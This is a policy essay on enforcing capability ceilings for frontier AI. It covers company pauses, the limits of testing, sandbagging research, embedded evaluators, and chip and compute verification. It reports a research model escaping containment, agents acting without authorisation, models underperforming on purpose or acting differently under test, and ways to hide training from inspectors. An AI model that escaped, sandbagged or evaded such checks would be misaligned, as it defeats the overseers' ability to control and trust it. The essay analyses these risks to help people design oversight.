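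OpenAI's second large pause ran from 20 September to 1 October, after an internal research model escaped a restricted training environment and gained limited internet access. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) attributes the escape to a gap in the filtering of internet address requests, and reports that the kill switch failed. The pause was slightly shorter than the one in August but broader, covering training and evaluation of OpenAI's most capable models. During it, the company also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at completing tasks. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) quotes OpenAI's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

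KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that reinforcement learning and internal use of the frontier models resumed on 1 October. (It dates the escape to 2 September, but the later date fits the timing of the pause.) Frontier training now runs without live internet access. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, adds that a central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to staff use, and another before release. These changes have outlasted the pause, but they restrict how OpenAI builds stronger models and do not limit how strong the models may become.

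The pauses are evidence that an AI company will sometimes slow down even when its rivals do not. According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had suggested that no company could slow development alone without help from regulators. OpenAI did slow down alone, at least briefly. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that when OpenAI announced the first pause, Anthropic replied that its own safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require one. Both companies were slowing some releases but not stopping.

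OpenAI also had strong self-interested reasons to pause. A model that breaks into other organisations' computers exposes its developer to lawsuits, regulation and angry customers. By late October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Much of the harm from these accidents therefore fell on OpenAI itself, whereas most of the harm from the worldwide catastrophe that a ceiling is mainly meant to prevent would fall on others.

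### Limiting users instead of models

Anthropic lets only selected users access its Mythos models, its most capable line. This gives defenders time to repair software before attackers have the same tools, and Anthropic gives up some sales while the restriction lasts.

But these limits did not apply inside the company, whereas a ceiling would. Anthropic's own researchers worked with Mythos Preview, and later that year the company produced the stronger Mythos 5.2.

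Restricted release may even make it easier for a company to keep building, because it can earn money from a few trusted customers, use the model for research and sell a safer version to everyone else. It would lose more under a human-level cap, which would also take away the research benefits and the chance to widen access later.

### The race to the top

Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that competition can also make companies more careful, which he calls a "race to the top". A company shows that a safer practice is possible and attracts employees and customers who value it, which pressures its rivals to copy it. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's practices influenced their choice. Once a few have done so, he says, other companies become much more interested in that practice.

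There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. Many modelled their safety frameworks on Anthropic's, and OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. Amodei writes that Anthropic has often given up revenue or substantial parts of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission. Outsiders would struggle to check how much it gave up, because they can't see what it would otherwise have built or sold.

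The practices that spread this way, such as reports, tests and access rules, have mostly required companies to give up little. A human-level cap would be much harder to spread by example, because a capped developer would give up more as the frontier advanced, and rivals that declined to copy it would gain customers for as long as the difference lasted. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better when the company setting the example is the leader, though being ahead also speeds up the field. A leader that capped its AI would eventually lose that position.

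His September essay also separates what one company can do alone from what requires others. Anthropic committed immediately to embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to the company. It asked for coordination among companies in democratic countries, and then between governments, to slow the growth of capability. By November, it had begun working with such evaluators and had taken other voluntary steps toward the laws Amodei proposed. He still considered stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable, though he wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

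Embedded evaluators could help maintain a ceiling because they could see unreleased models and report a breach, but their presence alone doesn't require a company to keep any limit. Accepting them is also a smaller sacrifice for a leading developer than giving up its next model, which helps explain why Anthropic could promise them without waiting for anyone else.

Critics such as Williams and Freund worry that companies that copied Anthropic's framework will also copy its retreat, taking it as permission to weaken their own commitments, perhaps without adopting the new reports. They argue that if Anthropic believes only collective action can solve the problem, it should push harder for regulation. Even without regulation, it could commit to minimum spending on its safety goals or require board approval to release very capable models.

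Some critics come from inside the companies. *AISN #81* (Center for AI Safety, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (Digital Market Reports, 2026) reports that by early October David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also left and called the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slowed down when necessary.

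The people who resigned had a closer view than most outsiders, though their resignations don't show whether a particular safeguard was inadequate. Resignations can also put pressure on a company. Siddiqui lists employee departures and warnings from former researchers among the pressures behind OpenAI's more cautious attitude in September. If a company publicly adopted a ceiling and then abandoned it, the most immediate penalty might be losing staff who had joined because of it. That penalty would be weaker if no rival offered a stricter policy, because quitting would then mean leaving frontier AI work altogether.

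### What has lasted

OpenAI's two large pauses lasted about 25 days in total. Each followed a specific incident or test result, and OpenAI itself decided when its repairs were good enough to resume. Anthropic's pledge could have required a much longer and more expensive stop, but Anthropic withdrew it before using it.

Companies have also accepted some lasting burdens. OpenAI's extra monitoring uses computing power every day, and evaluators inside Anthropic need staff time and access to secrets. These burdens are easier to accept than a cap at human level because the company can still release a better model next year, even if faster rivals erode its lead.

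A unilateral ceiling would eventually use up any lead. If a developer with a six-month lead stops at the ceiling and its rivals keep advancing at their previous pace, they will catch up after six months and be 18 months ahead after two years. A two-week pause would shorten the same lead by about a twelfth. OpenAI's conduct makes it plausible that a developer would accept a loss that small without a law or an agreement, at least after a frightening incident, but no developer has yet accepted anything close to the loss a ceiling would cause.

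## Testing whether a model is under the ceiling

To enforce a ceiling, someone has to show that a model can't do more than the limit allows, which is much harder than showing that it can do something. If an instance finishes a job that takes a good programmer 40 hours, it clearly has that ability. If it fails, it may lack the ability, or it may have had poor tools, a badly worded instruction or too little time. Tests therefore give a lower bound on what a model can do, while a ceiling needs an upper bound. OpenAI ran into this problem with Astra in August 2026, when it reported that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in the model.

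A model that fails a task many times in a row may still be able to do it. If a model fails 30 independent attempts, its true success rate could still be as high as 9.5%, because a model with that rate would fail all 30 about one time in twenty. At that rate, a customer who made 20 attempts would have an 86% chance of at least one success. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1%, a tester would need 299 failures in a row. These figures also assume that the model performed as well as it could.

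### The steps of a compliance test

No regulator has tested a model against a per-instance ceiling, but METR's measurements of time horizons are close to what such a test would involve. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains METR's method.

The tester first chooses tasks. METR uses more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the result of each. A ceiling test would need some tasks too hard for the experts who define the limit, because otherwise a model at expert level and one far above it could both get full marks. The regulator should fix the tasks and the pass mark before anyone sees the results.

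The tester then needs to know how people perform on the same tasks. METR pays skilled professionals, with an average of about five years' relevant experience, to attempt most of the tasks, and averages the times of those who succeed. They start each task without background knowledge of it, so METR describes a two-hour task as one that a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the project might need only 30 minutes. A two-hour limit is therefore stricter when it is based on newcomers' times than when it is based on those of a project's own staff.

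The next step is elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. METR uses a small, separate set of tasks to choose a scaffold and fix failures unrelated to ability. A tester enforcing a ceiling would have to go further, giving the instance all the reasoning time, tools and memory the rule permits. The tester would probably also fine-tune it, training it a little more on similar tasks, because the developer's own staff could do the same.

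To score a model, METR runs it six times on each task, about 1,000 runs in all, and checks whether it cheated or ran out of tokens. METR then fits a curve relating the chance of success to task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%. This process usually takes at least one or two weeks. The horizon does not show how much success varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long and always failed on another third.

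Finally, the tester needs to leave a margin below the ceiling, because people will keep finding better ways to use a model after it passes. Frequent retesting would allow a smaller margin.

### When models outgrow the tasks

In the first half of 2026, the best models became too capable for METR's tasks to measure precisely. The Claude Opus 4.5 figure below comes from a METR statement quoted in *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50%-time horizon of around 4 hrs 49 mins*, and the Claude Opus 4.6 figure comes from Cotra (2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

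| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | At least 16 hours | About 8.5 to 55 hours |

If the ceiling were 20 hours, a regulator that required 95% confidence could not have certified any of the three models. The estimate for Opus 4.5 is less than a quarter of that, but its confidence interval extends past 20 hours. METR had too few long tasks to give the confident upper bound that a ceiling requires, though it did not believe that Opus 4.5 was really that capable. It now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with those tasks.

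Longer tasks would help, but they are hard to calibrate. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the human completion times for long tasks are more often guesses than measurements. A reader commenting on *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* adds that fewer people can finish longer tasks at all. The tester may therefore run out of qualified humans at about the level where the ceiling applies.

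Errors in the human times also affect every model's result. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found that a systematic error as large as the difference between individual people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. A measured horizon of 16 hours could then be as low as 7 hours or as high as 37. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. But the horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. These errors therefore matter less for a pacing agreement, which depends mainly on the rate of progress, than for a ceiling, which depends on the level.

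An hour of human time also does not represent the same amount of AI ability everywhere on the scale. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A safety margin of, say, 20% would therefore represent more ability at some limits than at others.

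METR published new measurements in November, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The title describes the relevant capabilities as "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models were weaker where the work needed judgement. When METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

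The choice of tasks can therefore decide whether a model is judged to be under the ceiling. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real work from Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that lead its capability index. A regulator that used the index would probably put those two above a ceiling at the level of a domain expert, since GPT-5 had already exceeded that level in 2025, but a regulator that used Epoch AI's office work would judge them to be under it.

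### A score just under the line

A model can also become more capable after its test. A new scaffold doesn't always make much difference. METR tested Opus 4.5 in Claude Code, Anthropic's commercial scaffold for programming, and found no significant change, according to *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*. But that test compared two good scaffolds available at the same time, so it is weak evidence about the tools people might build a year later. More inference compute is a surer way to raise performance on tasks with a reliable check, as in the earlier example where a fourth attempt took a model over the ceiling. Further training can raise performance even more, so any retraining should require a new test.

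Suppose a regulator must judge whether a new model is under a limit of 150, GPT-5's score on Epoch AI's index. The model scores 148 with a standard error of 2 points, so the 95% interval runs from about 144 to 152 and includes the limit. If the regulator had no earlier reason to favour one level over another, there is a 16% chance that the model's true level is above the limit.

A lenient regulator would pass every model that scored below 150. A strict one would pass a model only if its whole interval were below 150, which means a score below about 146. The table gives the chance that a model at each true level would pass.

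| True level | Lenient rule (score below 150) | Strict rule (score below 146) |
|---|---|---|
| 145 | 99% | 69% |
| 147 | 93% | 31% |
| 149 | 69% | 7% |
| 151 | 31% | 0.6% |
| 153 | 7% | 0.02% |

The lenient rule passes a model at 151, which is over the limit, almost a third of the time. The strict rule nearly always catches that model, but it also bans a legal model at 147 more than two-thirds of the time. The model that scored 148 would pass the lenient rule and fail the strict one.

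The index rose by 20 points between Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and GPT-5, released in August 2025. At that pace, the strict rule's 4-point margin would set the developer back a little under three months. If the regulator subtracted another 3 points for later improvements in scaffolds, the pass mark would fall to 143 and the developer would lose about two more months.

Developers could also improve their odds by submitting several versions of a model. If a company submitted three slightly different versions of a model at 151, and the errors were independent, at least one would pass 67% of the time under the lenient rule and about 2% of the time under the strict rule. A regulator could average several tests of each model to reduce random error, but averaging would not remove a mistake in the human baseline, which affects every test in the same way.

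The choice between the rules depends on which mistake is worse. Someone who wants a ceiling because a single uncontrolled system could cause a catastrophe should prefer the strict rule and accept that it will ban some models that comply. The lenient rule is easier to justify if a model slightly over the line is only slightly more dangerous than one slightly under it, which seems likely for most individual models. But a regulator that always tolerates a small excess has in effect set a higher ceiling.

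### Measures that developers can distort

Developers usually have a reason to inflate benchmark scores. But if there were a ceiling, a developer with a strong model would want a lower score, so a regulator would need tests whose scores are hard to deflate as well as inflate.

In November 2026, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that developers base shared limits partly on pretraining loss. During pretraining, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published its own figures even though, as Pachocki acknowledges, they gave competitors a clearer picture of its position (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

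Loss has remained a good measure of progress while many benchmarks have become obsolete, as Lorica (2026) observes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*. OpenAI's loss figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) point out in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did from 2022 to 2025.

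Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Kaplan welcomes the proposal and calls loss an excellent research tool, but finds three drawbacks in using it as a limit. One is that loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, the second stage of training. According to Kaplan's figures, reported in 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应：只盯一个指标不够* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal capability index. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3.

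Kaplan also argues that a developer could very easily make its model's loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit that covered only pretraining would push companies to do more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and some evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

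Kaplan would therefore track loss together with the finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Anthropic had already proposed three other measures in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its research AI performs, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Most of these measures would help show whether development is going too fast for safety. Testing whether a model is under a ceiling requires measuring the finished model's capability, and for that Kaplan relies on an index much like Epoch AI's, which has the same problems near the ceiling.

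Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think it plausible that existing pretrained models are already good enough for further training alone to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher. If so, even a complete freeze on loss would not keep instances at human level. The AI Futures Project still thinks a limit on loss would do some good, because it would slow development. Larsen, Lifland and Westover also want technical auditors to read the training methods and data, because auditors could not tell from the loss figure alone whether a company had distorted it.

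### Deliberate underperformance

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on a capability test. A developer can train a model to do it, and a model might also do it on its own. A ceiling would create a stronger incentive to sandbag than today's safety frameworks do, because a high score would bar the company from using the model rather than just require more safeguards.

In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute, the research organisation FAR.AI and Anthropic tested how well evaluators could catch sandbagging. One team prepared five models. Two were sandbaggers, each able to score at least 10 percentage points higher on some task than it normally did. The other three were honest but had odd habits that might look suspicious. A second team had to identify the sandbaggers.

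The second team spent 160 person-hours reading the models' answers, trying different prompts and examining the models' internal activity. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It missed one sandbagger and labelled all three honest models as sandbaggers. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, it classified two of the five correctly. Random guessing would have got two and a half right on average. Even in an easier trial game, where the first team had made little effort to deceive, the evaluators missed one of two sandbaggers.

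Training on a single correct example from the tested task restored full performance in every sandbagging model. The evaluators still had trouble identifying which models were sandbagging, because training sometimes also improved models that weren't.

This result supports the AI Futures Project's view that sandbagging is likely to be detectable. The project proposes fine-tuning models on the kind of task being tested and having AI auditors review all of a company's AI research for signs that it had trained a model to underperform. A ceiling also makes the evaluators' job easier because they don't have to prove that anyone cheated. If a little training raises the score of a model that wasn't sandbagging from 147 to 152, its developer could presumably do the same, so the regulator can reasonably count the higher score.

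Fine-tuning may not be enough, for several reasons. Taylor and colleagues caution that their sandbaggers may have been easier to restore than models that underperform in pursuit of their own goals. They used one base model and only ten test models across both games, so the results don't give reliable detection rates. The tasks had clear right answers, which much expert work lacks. Training on other kinds of task did not restore performance, so a regulator would need examples of every ability it wanted to check.

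Those examples would be scarce at the ceiling. In the experiment, the correct examples came from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.1. A regulator testing the strongest model in the world would have no stronger model to supply them, and for an ability beyond any human expert it might have no correct examples at all. It could try to detect such abilities with problems whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as mathematical proofs that a computer can verify.

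Larsen and colleagues are also less confident than the AI Futures Project was in its earlier proposal. In discussing limits on loss, they say that a company's choice of training data could lower a score in a way that would be hard to undo through elicitation. The main defence would then be the audit of development, which works only if the auditors see complete records.

A model's behaviour may complicate tests even if its developer is honest. Apollo Research, an organisation that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, warns that some models can tell a test from real use and act differently in each. It argues that evaluators therefore need deeper access to models than asking questions and reading the answers.

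### What embedded evaluators can see

Outside testers can examine only the models that a company gives them. METR does not claim to cover every important release. Its time horizon page, last updated in May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among the models without a measurement. A ceiling would also cover models that a company keeps for its own use, which are even harder to check. According to Apollo Research, staff may start using an internal model before anyone has assessed it thoroughly, and discover what it can do through everyday work.

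Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. An embedded evaluator can examine checkpoints (intermediate versions of the model), training data, reward signals and the company's response to warning signs. If there were a ceiling, the evaluator could test a model during training, before it went over the limit. The evaluator could also look for training meant to lower a score, and learn which scaffolds the company's staff use to get the best results.

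Evaluators also see evidence that companies would not publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) found that a 2026 Anthropic risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence, such as internal evaluations, in its section on automated research. Readers outside the company could not have checked the claims based on that evidence.

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two leading American developers, now host evaluators. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access. The team's six members work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations in November. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026),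 Apollo Research will have six people inside the company for four months, and METR will assess misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Mowshowitz welcomes the work but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

These teams mainly study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work. None of them has the job of enforcing a capability limit. To check a ceiling, they would need a full list of the company's models and training runs, the right to test any checkpoint without notice, and enough computing power to elicit its best performance.

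They would also need to be able to report their findings. Anthropic was allowed to remove confidential information from METR's October assessment, and said it did so to avoid helping other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions and disclose which of them depended on the removed evidence. Apollo Research cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. It may, however, say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

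These restrictions might do less harm to a ceiling than to a general risk assessment, since an evaluator could report whether a model passed without revealing how the company built it. But rivals would then have to trust the result without seeing the evidence. In the assurance game, a developer had to be more than 75% sure that its rival would cap, and it might not be that sure if it distrusted the evaluator that certified the rival's model.

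*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) gives reasons to distrust METR. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it grants METR. Anthropic agrees that evaluators should be independent and says they should not own shares in the company they evaluate, but a rule about shares doesn't address friendships or the company's power to end the arrangement, which would matter most if an evaluator found a model above the ceiling.

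Even with more staff and firmer rights, an evaluator could test every model it knows about and still miss one that the company trained somewhere else.

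## Checking chips and data centres instead of models

A developer that trained a forbidden model out of its evaluators' sight would still need a lot of hardware. When Meta trained Llama 3.1, each Nvidia H100 chip performed roughly 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 operations would occupy 30,000 chips for about 96 days. Those chips need a large building, tens of megawatts of power and a very fast network, and only a few companies make them. Inspectors can count chips and read electricity meters without judging how capable a model is.

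Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe how checks on chips and data centres could work. They mainly consider two governments that distrust each other, so they assume that a cheater has a state's resources. A regulator checking a company in its own country would have an easier job, because it could demand more access and punish lies. But these checks are meant to catch large training runs, and a per-instance cap allows a large run if the resulting model stays under the cap.

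### From declared sites to confirmed records

Each company first registers every data centre that holds AI chips, along with each chip's identifying number. Inspectors then ask to see a random sample of the chips. If a company had secretly moved 2% of its chips, a sample of 150 would include at least one missing chip about 95% of the time. Cameras and guarded exits make it harder to remove chips between visits.

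Inspectors also have to find out whether the company declared all its chips and data centres. New chips are fairly easy to trace, because fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced ones and a register could track each chip from the plant to its data centre. The millions of chips already in use are harder to trace, since nobody has tracked them centrally. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking suppliers' records and ordinary and infrared satellite images for undeclared sites. Inspectors could also compare a data centre with its plans to make sure it has no hidden rooms, as nuclear inspectors do. Scher and Thiergart would rely mainly on tracing chips, because they expect searches for secret buildings to work well only for very large ones, perhaps those with more than 50,000 chips.

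The company then records what its chips do. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a log of every job, with its chip-hours, the type of chip and the person or account responsible. For inference, the log also includes the model, the number of tokens and whether the output goes back into training. The entry for a research job links to any other jobs or agents it started. The company sorts the jobs into research that improves capabilities and everything else, publishes the totals every two weeks or so, and describes perhaps 30 randomly chosen projects from the second group. An outside auditor checks the result. Anthropic has already published figures on how it divides its computing power, and plans to let outside evaluators monitor them.

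A dishonest company could log a training run as inference, so inspectors need a way to tell the two apart. Training a large model links thousands of chips that constantly exchange updates, while efficient inference needs only dozens or a few hundred closely linked chips. The difference often shows up in power use and network traffic. But a company could disguise training by making it less efficient, which would add perhaps 20% to the cost. Scher and Thiergart propose letting an inspector read the code once while the site does approved work, and record the site's normal pattern. The inspector would then need to see the code again only if the pattern changed.

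Finally, a verifier has to confirm the records. In partial re-running, the developer saves its data, settings and intermediate versions of the model. The verifier repeats short stretches of the training run in a data centre that both sides trust and compares the results. Compute accounting then subtracts all the confirmed work from the total the chips could have done, to show that too little remains for a forbidden run. Chips often repeat calculations to save memory, which complicates the subtraction. A company might report a run of 10^25 operations when its chips performed 1.5 × 10^25. The extra 5 × 10^24 could be repeated calculations or an unreported second training run.

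The table gives Scher and Thiergart's feasibility ratings and the development times they expected in November 2024.

| Mechanism | What it detects or prevents | Feasibility and time | What it exposes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip register | Chips that go missing or change hands | High, under 1 year | Who owns the chips and where they are |
| Location signals | A chip far from its declared site | High, 2–4 years | A rough location |
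| Activity patterns | Work unlike the approved work | High, under 2 years | Code, during the inspector's visits |
| Compute accounting | Enough unexplained chip time for a violation | Medium, under 1 year | How the company uses its chips |
| Partial re-running | False records of a training run | Medium, 1–5 years | Code, data and weights, if the trusted site leaks |
| Limits on data traffic | Training spread across groups of chips | High, under 2 years | Network equipment, but no code |
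| Inference-only chips | Efficient training | Medium, 1–4 years | Very little |
| Hardware guarantees | Breaches of whatever rules the chips carry | Medium, 2–5 years | Little beyond the result, if the hardware is secure |

Location signals rely on the speed of light. If a chip answers a server within two milliseconds, it must be within 300 kilometres of that server. The chip signs its answer with a secret key, so someone who extracted the key could make another device answer in the chip's place.

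Greater access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who could read all of a company's code would not need special chips to tell training from inference, but they would see the company's most valuable secrets. A domestic regulator could probably insist on that access. Rival governments would find such access much harder to accept, so the slower technical methods matter more to them.

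### Limiting the traffic between chips

Scher and Thiergart consider limits on data traffic especially promising because such limits could use mostly existing equipment and require no access to code. In their example, which uses the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the operator divides a data centre into pods of 128 chips, with fast links inside each pod and slow ones between pods.

In ordinary training, each pod has to send and receive a correction for every parameter after each step. That comes to about 810 gigabytes every 6.2 seconds, or 131 gigabytes a second in each direction. A pod running inference that reads 40,000 tokens a second, at 17 bits per token, needs only 85 kilobytes a second, so ordinary training needs about 1.5 million times as much traffic.

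Newer training methods narrow the gap by sending less data between pods. If each pod trains alone for 100 steps between exchanges and compresses the corrections a hundredfold, the required bandwidth falls to about 13 megabytes a second. Scher and Thiergart suggest a limit of 125 kilobytes a second, which is enough for text but would make even this kind of training about 100 times slower.

At that speed, loading the model into a pod would take 75 days, so the operator would need short periods of fast traffic, perhaps once every 48 hours. A cheat could exchange corrections during those periods, but its pods would have to train alone for almost 28,000 steps in between. The experiments that Scher and Thiergart discuss went at most 500 steps between exchanges. Images and video are a bigger problem, because they may need more traffic than the limit allows. Sites that handled them would need a looser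 limit and closer supervision.

### Chips that enforce the rules themselves

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors all data going in and out of the chip. This guarantee processor could certify that a model took less than a stated amount of computation to train, without revealing the exact figure or anything else about the model. If someone tried to open the enclosure, it would erase its secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

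The processor could enforce rules as well as report on them. The owner, a regulator or a group of governments could control the rules. Chips would need regular updates, perhaps every three months, and a chip that missed one would stop working. Under one proposed rule, which comes very close to a ceiling, the chips would require regular capability tests during training and stop the training if the model passed a set threshold.

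Such a rule would work only as well as its tests, and a developer could train a model to underperform on them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that preventing this is a very difficult open problem. The processors might be able to check that no such training had taken place, but doing so without exposing the developer's secrets would be hard. A half-trained model might also fail tests that it would pass after a little more training, so the regulator would still have to test the finished model.

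None of this hardware is ready at the necessary scale and level of security. Patell and Guest wrote in *Demonstrating Restraint* (February 2026) that it might take several more years to develop. A version that sits beside existing chips could come sooner, since Scher and Thiergart expected it to take one or two years to develop and another year to produce and install. Both sides would have to trust that the manufacturer had not built in a hidden weakness. Attackers might also extract a key or get through the enclosure without setting off its alarm. Scher and Thiergart don't expect the mechanisms now being designed to withstand a superintelligent attacker. Capping each instance would not remove that threat if a large collective of capped instances can be superintelligent, as some definitions allow.

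Even perfect hardware would provide no information about chips that lack it. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests matching every publicly available model to a verified training run. If every model had a match, a large unverified run would be less likely. But this wouldn't reveal models that a company kept for its own researchers, and a ceiling would cover those too. If equipped chips were scarce, developers could reserve them for testing finished models. That would suit a ceiling fairly well, because a ceiling limits what a model can do rather than how the developer trained it.

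### Why the same limit soon permits more

Better algorithms reduce the computation that a given level of capability requires, by a factor of about six a year according to Ho and colleagues. To hold capability still, a training limit that starts at L must fall after t years to

L / 6^t

At a sixfold yearly reduction, a limit of 10^26 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and about 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The amount of hardware that inspectors need to find would fall just as fast. The run that took 30,000 chips 96 days would need about 830 chips for the same time two years later. After about two years and four months, a single pod of 128 chips could complete the run in a year without exchanging anything with other pods, so the traffic limit would no longer prevent it. The sixfold rate is an estimate and may not continue, but even a threefold rate would cut the necessary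 limit to a ninth in two years.

Recent disclosures suggest that the usual limit of 10^26 training operations is already out of date. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, a California law on frontier AI. IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that since June the company has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying only on the higher threshold had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation. If algorithms keep improving sixfold a year, the tenfold cut offsets only about 15 months of progress. Aguirre's proposed cap of 10^27 is more than ten times what most of the 2026 Claude models used.

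A forum commenter, backslashN, considers Anthropic's disclosure very bad news for agreements that rely on counting compute (*backslashN's Shortform*, 2026). Plan A would publish algorithmic advances, assuming that monitors watch every group of chips large enough to use them. If frontier models need less compute than people thought, more unmonitored groups are large enough to use those advances. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, replies that Anthropic's statement covers most of its models rather than all, so the strongest may have used more compute. Nesov thinks the important question is how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need. That reply is more reassuring for a ceiling as high as Plan A's than for one at the level of a good expert, which weaker models trained with less compute may already exceed.

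A regulator can still use compute thresholds to decide which models to test first. They work less well as the ceiling itself, because the regulator would have to keep lowering them at a rate nobody can measure precisely.

### Hiding one strong model among many permitted instances

Inspectors enforcing a pause can treat any large use of AI chips as suspicious, but a per-instance ceiling allows developers to run enormous numbers of instances. Their total computation is therefore little evidence of how strong each instance is. Running a model takes roughly two operations per token for each active parameter, meaning each parameter the model uses for that token. A site that performs 10^19 useful operations a second could run a million instances of a model with 50 billion active parameters, each producing 100 tokens a second, or 100,000 instances of a model ten times as large at the same speed.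 The number of chips and the electricity bill could be the same in both cases.

The permitted chips could also train a forbidden model. Suppose a company has a million chips of the kind described earlier, all supposedly running capped instances. A training run of 10^26 operations would use about 3% of their capacity over 90 days. Dean and Larsen argue that thorough auditing could limit the error in a company's accounts to about 6%, even if the company had strong reasons to cheat. If that means 6% of all its computing, the company could hide 1.9 × 10^26 operations in those 90 days, almost enough for two such runs.

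An error of that size would do much less harm to a pacing agreement than to a ceiling. Dean and Larsen give an example in which pacing cuts the share of computing that goes to capability research from 66% to 20%. If the true share were 26%, the agreement would still have slowed research a great deal. But a ceiling fails if the company uses the undetected 6% to train one model above it.

The most direct response is to limit most sites to inference. If most chips could not train models efficiently, inspectors could concentrate on the few sites with chips that can. Today's specialised inference chips may not be limited enough, because an operator could adapt some of them for training. The AI Futures Project recommends preparing ways to convert existing sites to inference only, so that an international agreement could take effect quickly.

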